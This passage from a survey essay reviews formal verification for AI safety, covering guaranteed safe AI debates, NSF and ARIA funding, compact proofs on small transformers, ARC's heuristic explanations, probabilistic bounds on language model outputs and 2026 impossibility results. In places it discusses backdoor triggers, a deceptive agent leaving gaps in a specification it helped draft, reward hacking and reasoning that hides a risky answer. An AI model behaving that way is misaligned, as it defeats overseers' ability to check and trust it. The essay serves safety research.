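Nora Ammann, one of the paper's 17 authors, replied to both critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). Ammann accepted that a model is never a perfect copy of the world, but argued that it only has to be conservative in the right way. For example, a model can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value, and that bound is enough if the equipment is safe up to 60 degrees.

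Interval arithmetic works the same way, and its bounds may likewise be true but too loose to use. Knowing that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't help if the equipment fails at 40. The more complicated the situation, the more possibilities a model has to include to stay true. Eventually it may include some disaster whatever the AI does, and the verifier would then reject every useful action.

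Ammann's best example of a manageable model was a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but the engineers found that adding three springs to the model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledged that no one has proven a limit on the error from this simplification, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that anyone can prove they are cautious enough.

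One reader asked under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* how anyone would construct a cautious but useful model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another reader in the same discussion called the claim that such useful models are feasible "risible". This reader thought that monitoring a system for surprises was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can help show when it isn't. But the complaint is fair as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than a conditional proof can provide.

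A working example would have helped the proponents more than further argument. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explained Dalrymple's plan in 2023. About two years later, a commenter on the post complained that there was still no public prototype, not even for a simple video game, and gave this as the main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. By then ARIA, the British research agency, was funding a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, but the programme was too new for the lack of a prototype to count as a failure.

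## Shared funding and people who changed fields since 2023

Before 2023, alignment funders paid for verification only occasionally, and mostly through machine learning researchers they already knew. Two larger programmes, one in the United States and one in Britain, have since funded formal methods for AI safety. They reached many more verification researchers than the earlier grants did, including people who build neural network verifiers. But little of the work deals with what a capable AI system is trying to do, and the British programme has moved towards proofs about ordinary software.

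### What the US call required

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, published a call for proposals with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the partners planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme, in its category for risks from advanced AI. That is more than 30 times what it gave Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri for alignment research in 2022.

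Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their whole system and which assumptions about its surroundings this safety depended on. They also had to propose a way to measure how safe the system was and a plan to test their method. This is close to the system, environment and property that Seshia and colleagues had said a verifier needs. Projects with budgets above $800,000 had to include experiments on a real system that learns.

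Alignment research could have fit this call. NSF counted a system "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a safety failure, which describes the agent that learns to go to red things instead of doors. It also suggested that researchers might need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find behaviour that external testing would miss. Both universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, so an American alignment nonprofit was probably eligible.

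Neural network verification only partly fitted what NSF would fund. NSF thought that verifying safety for all possible inputs might be "difficult, if not impossible", and that researchers would often have to rely on systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions. It accepted experimental evidence as well as proofs. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although robustness in general was eligible. Certified robustness began as a defence against adversaries, so researchers working on it had to justify their proposals on other grounds.

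### The first 11 projects

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, all at universities. Grants averaged just under $1 million for work lasting up to three or four years. A typical team therefore had around $300,000 a year, enough for several graduate students, compared with about $60,000 in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round.

Sorted by main subject, the projects look like this:

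| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and power systems | 6 | A monitor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when needed (Princeton) |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | A learning method with precise guarantees and constraints (Pennsylvania) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT (Harvard) |
| Unfamiliar data | 1 | Algorithms that detect inputs unlike the training data (Wisconsin–Madison) |

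NSF's announcement names universities but not researchers, though two of the teams are fairly easy to guess from the participant list of a later workshop. Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta shared a project on assessing the safety of autonomous systems that learn. Dung Tran was the only workshop participant from Nebraska–Lincoln, and Weiming Xiang was the only one from Augusta. Both have worked on computing every output that a network can produce for a given set of inputs.

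UCLA and the University of Illinois shared the other project, on "sequential generation", which covers systems, such as language models, that produce output one piece at a time. Huan Zhang of Illinois and Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA attended the workshop. Zhang leads development of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that has won the annual competition several times.

The UCLA and Illinois project is the best evidence that the programme got verification researchers to take up alignment. NSF listed aligning AI systems with human values and societal norms among the project's aims, but alongside preventing bias and building public trust, and it did not mention systems with goals of their own. The researchers planned to check whether a model obeys stated constraints, which someone still had to supply.

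The Harvard project sounds closer to alignment as this field uses the term. Its title refers to safety in the "near and long term", and its researchers wanted theoretical assurances that a generative AI system will not stray from its intended behaviour. But their theory is about how to deploy AI systems, and there is no sign that the project uses neural network verifiers.

Most of the other projects continued research that control theorists were already doing. Researchers at Illinois and South Carolina, for example, planned to extend Simplex, an established design with the kind of simple backup controller that Gerwin Klein recommended to MIRI in 2014. These 11 projects are only part of the programme, because NSF selected more investigators after the second deadline, in January 2024.

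### What the grant holders concluded in 2025

The grant holders met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, and the organisers also invited researchers on machine learning theory and language models. *Science of Safe AI*, the participants' report on the day, lists four communities whose ideas AI safety needs: researchers who study human-AI interaction, machine learning theorists, developers of large general-purpose models, and formal methods researchers. The list does not include alignment researchers, though some of their work could come under large models.

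The participants valued formal verification for its worst-case guarantees, but acknowledged that it scales badly, requires assumptions about the environment, and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. In practice, it was difficult to put strong bounds on the behaviour of large language models. Some participants also worried that designers who exaggerate the worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, such as a car that brakes hard for every shadow.

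The workshop's participants came close to one alignment problem. The group on attacks discussed a robot whose training data somebody has manipulated so that a special signal makes it do something bad. The small network with the hidden trigger behaves in the same way. The participants had an outside attacker in mind, while alignment researchers worry that a system could develop such a trigger by itself. A method that reliably found hidden triggers would be useful in both cases.

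The workshop report's references are also a small sign that the two groups were reading more of each other's work. There are only 16, and they include *Reluplex*, the guaranteed safe AI paper, a benchmark of attacks on language models that Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, and a 2024 paper on adversarial training inside a model's hidden layers. The verification survey and the safety agenda from 2020 and 2021 had just one reference in common. However, the workshop's organisers set out to combine perspectives, so their list was likely to be broader than a technical survey's.

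### ARIA's original plan

The British programme was much more directly connected to alignment. David Dalrymple, who had published the Open Agency Architecture on an alignment forum, joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (November 2023), he described the area he wanted to fund. The document's sources include the neural network verification competition, a post on the strategy of DeepMind's alignment team, and Anthropic's views on AI safety.

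The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It started in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally had three strands:

- *Scaffolding* would supply the languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- *Machine learning* would produce AI systems that could use those tools.
- *Applications* would try out the method on physical systems and operations, such as energy grids and supply chains.

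Together they were meant to show how a "gatekeeper" could work. A powerful AI would propose, say, a plan for running an electricity grid, and the plan would take effect only if it came with a proof that it met the specification. The programme also depended on political agreement. According to Nora Ammann, who now directs it, the original thesis was that success would help to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

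### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine learning strand shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial development would soon produce many of the abilities he had wanted to fund. He told colleagues he would probably not select any team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping, and the chief executive agreed.

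ARIA had set aside £18 million for the strand, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, and moved it to the tools. In hindsight, this looks like a good decision. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its general-purpose model Claude had written formal security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code, and had found bugs that people had missed for years. A publicly funded team that had started training its own model for such work in 2026 would have had trouble keeping up.

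ARIA then also dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could offer a safer way to benefit from it. ARIA concluded that fast progress had proved this assumption wrong. In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the near future. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient.

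Losing the gatekeeper matters more to alignment than losing the machine learning strand, because a gatekeeper can check what an AI proposes even if somebody else built it. But without an agreement to use gatekeepers, proofs no longer limit what the most powerful systems do. Proofs can still make a firewall or an operating system harder to break into, which reduces the damage that a hostile AI or a person using one could cause. But this doesn't restrain systems that people have freely given access to their accounts and equipment.

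Dalrymple favoured cybersecurity for two reasons. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data over dedicated wires but now send it over the internet, and capable AI makes them easier to attack. Researchers also find out quickly whether software works, which matters if AI will change society soon. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

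He had a precedent in a military programme that Kathleen Fisher ran at DARPA and discussed with MIRI in 2014. Verified components from that programme, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Fisher has since become ARIA's chief executive. At the time, the obstacle was that proofs required human effort, which grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA hopes AI will remove that obstacle.

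### Tools for AI agents

Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director in 2026, and he stayed on as a technical adviser. Under her thesis for the programme, most of the remaining work is on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs together. Existing proof software was designed for people. Ammann wants a shared store of models, specifications and proofs. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the store would accept a new theorem only if a small trusted program had checked the proof.

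With such a system, people would still have to review the specifications and the assumptions behind them, since a proof checker can't detect mistakes there. ARIA is funding research on how to help them, for example by showing them surprising cases that a specification allows. It also funds work on how groups can agree on acceptable risks. Alignment researchers would recognise much of this as outer alignment, though they usually study how to give an AI system a goal rather than how to write one down for a proof.

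The checker could be useful to AI developers too. Dalrymple pointed out that a proof has to cover every case, not just the tested ones, which makes reward hacking much harder for a model that is learning to program. A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, as it was for the robot vacuum cleaner.

The programme still depends on other people's alignment research. Ammann lists as open questions how aligned and reliable AI agents will be and whether people will still be able to steer frontier models through 2030. A trusted checker would reject a false proof from a deceptive agent. But if that agent had also helped draft the specification, it could have left a gap in it, and a correct proof would not rule out the behaviour that the gap allowed.

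ARIA's 2026 call for proposals was entirely about verifying systems that matter for security. Some teams would build and verify these systems, and others would try to break them. By October the agency was funding eight projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Of these subjects, containing agents has the clearest link to alignment, because a verified barrier works whatever goal the agent has.

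In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme into a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". According to ARIA's page on the original area, its whole remit continues and no active funding was affected, so the move seems to have changed the area's name more than the research.

### What neural network verifiers gained from ARIA

Builders of neural network verifiers have gained rather little directly. In August 2026 ARIA listed 22 projects in the theoretical part of the tools strand. Many use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to combine different kinds of model. Only one, Stefano Gogioso's project on faster calculations with the large arrays of numbers inside networks, has neural network verification in its title. It and six others were listed as closed, which may just mean finished.

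Two of the active projects are close to the subject. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who co-wrote Cordeiro and colleagues' paper on specification languages for networks, works with Robert Atkey on a logic for verified machine learning. Alessandro Abate, one of the 17 people who wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, leads a project on certifying AI agents. The list also included a project, now closed, by the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Few other funders have paid for all three kinds of research in one programme.

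In Ammann's thesis, neural networks appear mainly as controllers of physical systems, or as certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but fairly easy to check, and whose existence proves the property that people care about. A small example shows how this works. Let x be a machine's distance above or below its target, and let a network change x at every step by

u(x) = −0.5 × ReLU(x) + 0.25 × ReLU(−x).

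One way to prove that the machine approaches its target is to find a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function. Here V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is just the size of x, will do:

- If x is positive, the next position is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so V falls by half.
- If x is negative, the next position is x − 0.25x = 0.75x, so V falls by a quarter.

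V therefore falls by at least a quarter at each step. After ten steps, the machine's distance is at most 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent, of what it was at the start. We can establish this without simulating the machine's path from every starting point.

In a realistic system nobody can guess V, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. They then have to prove that its output falls at every step for all x in some region. This is an input-output property of the two networks combined with the model of the machine. The proof above splits on the sign of x, as a complete verifier would. If certificates of this kind become common, neural network verifiers will have a new use.

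ARIA's change of plan has probably delayed this. ARIA dropped the second phase for machines and power grids, the applications where neural controllers are most useful. A verified firewall is ordinary code, which programmers can check without neural network verification tools.

### People who crossed over

People have moved in both directions since 2023, and some now hold positions that connect the two groups:

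- *Clark Barrett* co-wrote *Reluplex*, received an alignment grant and joined the guaranteed safe AI authors. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, he is now one of the key people at &Truth, a start-up that plans to prove AI-written software correct.
- *Sanjit Seshia* was a core author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. He has broadened his earlier work more than he has changed fields, and in 2024 he co-wrote a survey of formal verification for autonomous systems that rely on cameras.
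- *Alessandro Abate* brought his research on control and certificates to ARIA's programme, and has published with Joar Skalse, who works on alignment.
- *Agustín Martínez Suñé*, who defended the guaranteed safe AI paper against Andrew Dickson, moved from research at Oxford to a senior technical post on ARIA's programme. He also helps to run a fellowship for new AI safety researchers.
- *Nora Ammann* came from the other side. She spent nearly a decade on the risks of advanced AI and founded an organisation that brings AI researchers together with physicists and neuroscientists. She now directs a formal methods budget.
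- *Zico Kolter*, who developed one of the first certified defences with Eric Wong, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and went on to chair its safety and security committee. That gives a former verification researcher real influence at a frontier laboratory, but over decisions about safety in general and not over proofs.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and Nicholas Carlini helped write Anthropic's paper on the 123 libraries. Gross and Agrawal had earlier worked on proofs about small trained networks, and Carlini co-wrote both *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and a paper on certified robustness.

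Unlike Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar, who took up alignment before 2023 and mostly left proofs behind, Barrett, Gross and Agrawal have kept working on proofs, but now about software that AI writes or helps to verify. This is understandable, because a program has a fixed meaning and often an obvious specification, such as never reading memory that doesn't belong to it. As a result, closer contact between the two groups has not produced many more people who try to prove things about a large network's behaviour.

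Probably between several dozen and two hundred people spend much of their time on guaranteed safe AI. This rough estimate is based on two lists of names. The 2024 paper has 17 authors, and 25 people lead the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list. Abate is on both lists, so they name 41 people. That count omits the leaders' teams and everyone who works on ARIA's software or applications, but it includes many professors with other interests and eight people who led projects that have closed. Fewer than ten of the 41 seem to have worked much on proofs about trained networks.

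### How experts ranked formal verification

Funding and career changes show what some funders and researchers chose, but not what others in the field thought of verification. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people and received 53 usable responses between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics.

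Respondents rated the areas they knew about from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. A high importance score meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A high tractability score meant that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to rank the 76 areas with enough ratings.

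| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |
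| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Control theory applications in AI safety | 72 | 3.09 | 2.60 | 10–11 |

Formal verification came 54th, just behind decision theory, one of MIRI's traditional subjects. Raters gave it an importance score close to 4, which stood for "agree", but were close to neutral on whether $10 million would achieve much. NSF's first round of grants was almost exactly $10 million, although it covered many methods besides verification and paid for work over a longer period.

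Small differences in rank mean little with so few raters, and people who chose to rate formal verification may like it more than their colleagues do. The survey also closed before most of the recent progress in AI-written proofs. Raters might now be more optimistic about verifying the software around an AI system, though that progress hasn't made it much easier to prove properties of the network itself.

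The raters disagreed more about building AI systems that are easy to verify than about any other area in the survey. Their scores averaged near the middle of the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, because some raters thought the area very promising and others saw almost no point in it.

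## Research that combines proofs with alignment questions, 2024–2026

One reply to the doubts about deception was that a proof can refer to a network's internal states if somebody has worked out what those states represent. From 2024, researchers tried something like this on trained networks, starting with tiny ones. Verification groups later began studying circuits and language models too.

### How understanding a network shortens a proof

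Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. It had one layer and a single attention head, which gives each item in the input a weight and passes on the weighted mixture. The team trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

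The aim was to prove a lower bound on each copy's accuracy over all possible inputs. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, so a computer can try them all. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it becomes infeasible for longer lists. With 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the network does the task. It gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, and then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Given 50, 49, 30 and 10, it puts about 77 per cent of the weight on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so it outputs 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

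They used this knowledge to design 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" proof.

- The cubic proof relies on the output being a weighted mixture. Roughly, if the network is right about 50, 49, 49, 10, about 50, 30, 30, 10 and about a few similar lists, it must also be right about 50, 49, 30, 10. The computer then only has to check lists with at most three different numbers.
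- The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst about that group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

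The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. For lists of 20 numbers, it proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

The averaging trick addresses a weakness also found in interval arithmetic, which does not track how values are related. Suppose two parts of a network add y and −y + 0.1z to a score, where y lies between 0 and 1 and z between −1 and 1. The total is 0.1z, which is never below −0.1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. The trick moves the second part's average over z, which is −y, into the first part. The first part becomes 0, the second becomes 0.1z, and the bound becomes −0.1, which is exact. But one would expect this to help only if one knew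 that the second part hardly depends on z.

The sub-cubic proofs gave tighter bounds for those of the 151 networks whose attention weights fitted the simple description better. A proof can therefore test an explanation, since a good explanation should give a short proof of a tight bound. Gross said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that the project started as a way to get proofs and turned into a way to measure explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for that purpose.

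The worst obstacle was approximation error that nobody could explain. A simplified version of the attention calculation was close to the real one, which multiplies several tables of weights together. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. The problem already appeared in a one-layer network, and it could be much worse in a large model.

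Two follow-ups extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof about a layer of ReLUs that helps add numbers as on a clock face. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proves accuracy bounds for networks that learn a more general kind of arithmetic. For a substantial fraction of these networks, the bounds are close to the true accuracy.

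This work partly answers the doubt that anyone understands a network's inner workings well enough to prove things about them. People can understand a one-layer network that finds the largest of four numbers well enough to do so. The other main doubt, whether desired behavior can be specified exactly, doesn't arise here because the task has an exact specification.

### ARC's explanations that may be revised

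ARC funded the compact proofs project, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, provided the initial support. When the results came out in June 2024, Jacob Hilton explained in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* why ARC still considered provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact. Suppose each of 10,000 parts adds an error of either 1 or −1. Without more information, a proof must allow for a total error of 10,000. If the signs are independent, the total will usually be around 100, but it may be impossible to prove that they are independent. Hilton compared this to the digits of π, which look random although nobody has proved that each digit turns up a tenth of the time.

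ARC wants to assume there is no structure until somebody points some out, and to make a best guess on that basis. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. ARC compares the program that would make the guess to a proof checker. The checker takes a statement and a proof and decides whether the proof is valid, while ARC's program would take a quantity and some arguments about it and return an estimate. ARC tried the idea on the network that finds the largest number, following the cubic proof but estimating the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs had.

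ARC measures how good an explanation is by how much it leaves unexplained, in bits. Hilton illustrated this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". The eight inputs can take 2⁸ = 256 combinations of values, so without an explanation the result is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, which is 256 bits.

1. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107.
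2. The NOT gates in the top and bottom halves follow a pattern. Noticing this costs another 15 bits and removes about as many, so the total hardly changes.
3. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noticing this costs 7 more bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them is always true and no surprise is left. The total is 23 bits.

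Only the third explanation is also a proof. The first two are reasonable guesses that somebody could overturn by finding more structure. The bit counts also depend on starting assumptions. Noticing the OR takes 1 bit only if AND and OR are assumed to be equally likely at first, and nobody has a principled way to choose such assumptions for a trained network.

ARC gives up protection against anything nobody has noticed. This is a serious loss when the concern is deception, because a hidden trigger is the kind of structure that people might miss. For the small network with output x + 100 × ReLU(t − 0.99), an explanation that omits the ReLU would estimate that the output stays at or below 1, with no sign of a problem. A sound verifier would find the failure or return "unknown". ARC's answer is to build the explanation alongside the model during training, so that it can account for anything training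 puts there, including a backdoor. That seems to me the right direction, but in 2024 ARC was still designing the algorithms.

ARC has since adopted a target that is easier to check. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC wants predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling.

### Proving that a circuit matches its network

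Verification researchers also worked on interpretability. Interpretability researchers often look for a "circuit", a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. They usually check it by switching off the rest of the network and comparing outputs on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a proof instead of a sample. Guy Katz was also the first author of *Reluplex*.

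The method joins the full network to a copy that contains only the circuit, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier, α,β-CROWN, to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set amount. The networks were small image classifiers of the kind used in the annual competition. They classified images of handwritten digits, everyday objects or traffic signs, or pictures taken from a taxiing aircraft.

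Circuits found by sampling often failed when the input changed slightly. Depending on the task, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of them matched the full network throughout a small region around the sampled pictures. All of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found matched it throughout that region, and they were only a little larger. For everyday objects, for example, they averaged 19 filters (groups of units that detect a pattern) instead of 16. The search took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

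Hadad and colleagues also studied when a circuit is as small as it can be. Suppose three parts of a network compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one part changes the output, so a search that removes one part at a time stops at three parts, even though removing both copies of x₁ would leave the output unchanged. They proved that under certain conditions a simple search can't stop too early in this way.

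The circuit may also depend on which examples the researchers happened to use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that is guaranteed to find the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the set of examples.

These results make interpretability more reliable. Proving that a system ignores whether it is in training would also require comparing two copies of a network. But the proofs hold only for inputs close to known images, and they show that the circuit behaves like the network without showing what purpose either serves. If a network had a bad goal, even a perfectly verified circuit would have it too, and a person would still need to recognise it.

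### Bounds on what a language model will write

Two groups worked with the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token, which let them avoid reasoning about the model's billions of weights. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) searches the tree of possible responses to one prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A separate program, called an oracle, checks whether each finished response is acceptable. Suppose the search has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.20. The remaining 0.10 belongs to unfinished responses, which may turn out acceptable or unacceptable, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.70 and 0.80. These bounds are correct no matter when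 the search stops. The team called a prompt "risky" if the upper bound was below 0.9.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the test for toxic language, Gemma-3-12B was certifiably risky on 281 prompts and Qwen3-4B on 54. With the same compute limit, sampling certified up to 7.6 times fewer risky prompts. Each prompt took about two minutes on the toxicity and code tasks.

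One experiment came close to an alignment question, because people often judge a reasoning model's safety by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the code a model drafted in its reasoning was secure. The final answer was still certifiably risky in 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for another, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

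Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, studied much rarer failures. They borrowed a finding from interpretability, that harmful responses tend to push a model's internal values in a particular direction, and searched first among the responses that moved that way. The total probability of the harmful responses found can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a valid lower bound even if harmful responses don't follow that direction. They tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-4. In the experiments they reported in detail, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses within about 1,000 tokens, while the guided search usually proved a lower bound above zero. These bounds were at most about one in a million.

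This lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. BEAVER's bounds can show either, but BEAVER has so far handled only responses of up to 32 tokens because the tree grows quickly.

These methods partly answer the earlier doubts. They show that the size of a model need not prevent sound guarantees. They also use a judge in place of a written specification, as Christiano suggested in 2018, so their guarantees depend on the judge. In the toxicity test, the judge was a trained classifier, and the guarantee covers only what that classifier would call toxic. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Each proof also covers only a single prompt. Verifying a random sample of prompts of a certain kind can give an estimate of how many are risky, but the sample would almost certainly miss a very rare trigger.

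### The impossibility results of 2026

In March 2026 an independent researcher, Ayushi Agarwal, argued that no method can certify alignment in general. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, treats an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs and supposes that some mathematically defined objective gives each system an alignment score between 0 and 1. A system counts as aligned if its score is at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. A verification procedure takes a system and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". It may have three virtues:

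- *Soundness:* it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness:* it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
- *Tractability:* its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters.

According to Theorem 1, no sound and complete procedure is tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the result in *Reluplex* that verification is NP-complete, together with the standard assumption that such problems have no fast general method (P ≠ NP). For systems that can run any computer program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models have limited memory, so only the ReLU result applies to them.

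Theorem 2 states that a procedure that is sound and tractable can't be complete. It assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system behaves identically to some unaligned one. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 when its input x, a number between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when x is between those values. A procedure that never tests such an x can't tell them apart, so to be sound it must reject both.

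The two theorems are logically the same claim, that no procedure has all three properties. The second adds a separate reason, but I don't think that reason holds. Its proof assumes that the procedure learns about a system only by trying inputs, even though the definition gives it the system itself. A procedure that could read θ would only need to compare it with 0.05. Neural network verifiers do read the weights. If P equalled NP, there would be a fast, sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks whose inputs lie in fixed ranges, and Theorem 2 would be false as stated. Theorem 2 does apply to people who can only send prompts to a company's model.

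Theorem 1 is correct for ReLU networks, but it concerns only the worst case, as does the NP-completeness result it relies on. Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in the same paper as their aircraft proofs.

Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units and used interval arithmetic to check that its output stayed at or above 0.5 in a square region. The check succeeded when it covered up to 49 per cent of the region and was inconclusive when it covered 64 per cent or more. Interval bounds get looser as a region grows, which explains this result without an impossibility theorem.

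Other papers have since added stronger worst-case results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the three-way conflict to systems with finitely many states. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of an idealised type of transformer can require memory that grows exponentially. These results give good reason not to expect a universal alignment checker, though few verification researchers had promised one.

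### Specification languages

Agarwal's theorems assume a mathematically defined alignment objective, but verification researchers have had trouble writing down much simpler requirements. Cordeiro, Katz and nine colleagues complained in 2025 that their field had put efficient algorithms first and treated support for writing specifications as "secondary or unimportant".

Besides leaving out hidden units, the standard format, VNN-LIB, can refer to only one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues got around this kind of limit by joining the network and its circuit into a single network. The format is also verbose. Stating robustness for a picture of a digit takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Nobody had formally defined what statements in the format mean, so users can't easily check that a specification says what they intended. A specification also can't refer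 to a dataset, although researchers usually describe realistic inputs as small regions around the training examples.

Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, fix most of this. CAISAR can handle several networks and send the same specification to many verifiers. Vehicle can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the larger program that uses it.

Better specification languages would only help people write down properties they can already describe. Cordeiro and colleagues also found that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will actually receive, a problem alignment researchers would recognise.

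### Citations and teams

Most of this work draws on both literatures, but few of the teams were mixed.

| Work | Authors | Literature cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | A formal methods specialist with interpretability researchers | Both, including *Reluplex* and Christiano |
| Hadad and colleagues | One verification group | Both, mainly verifiers and interpretability |
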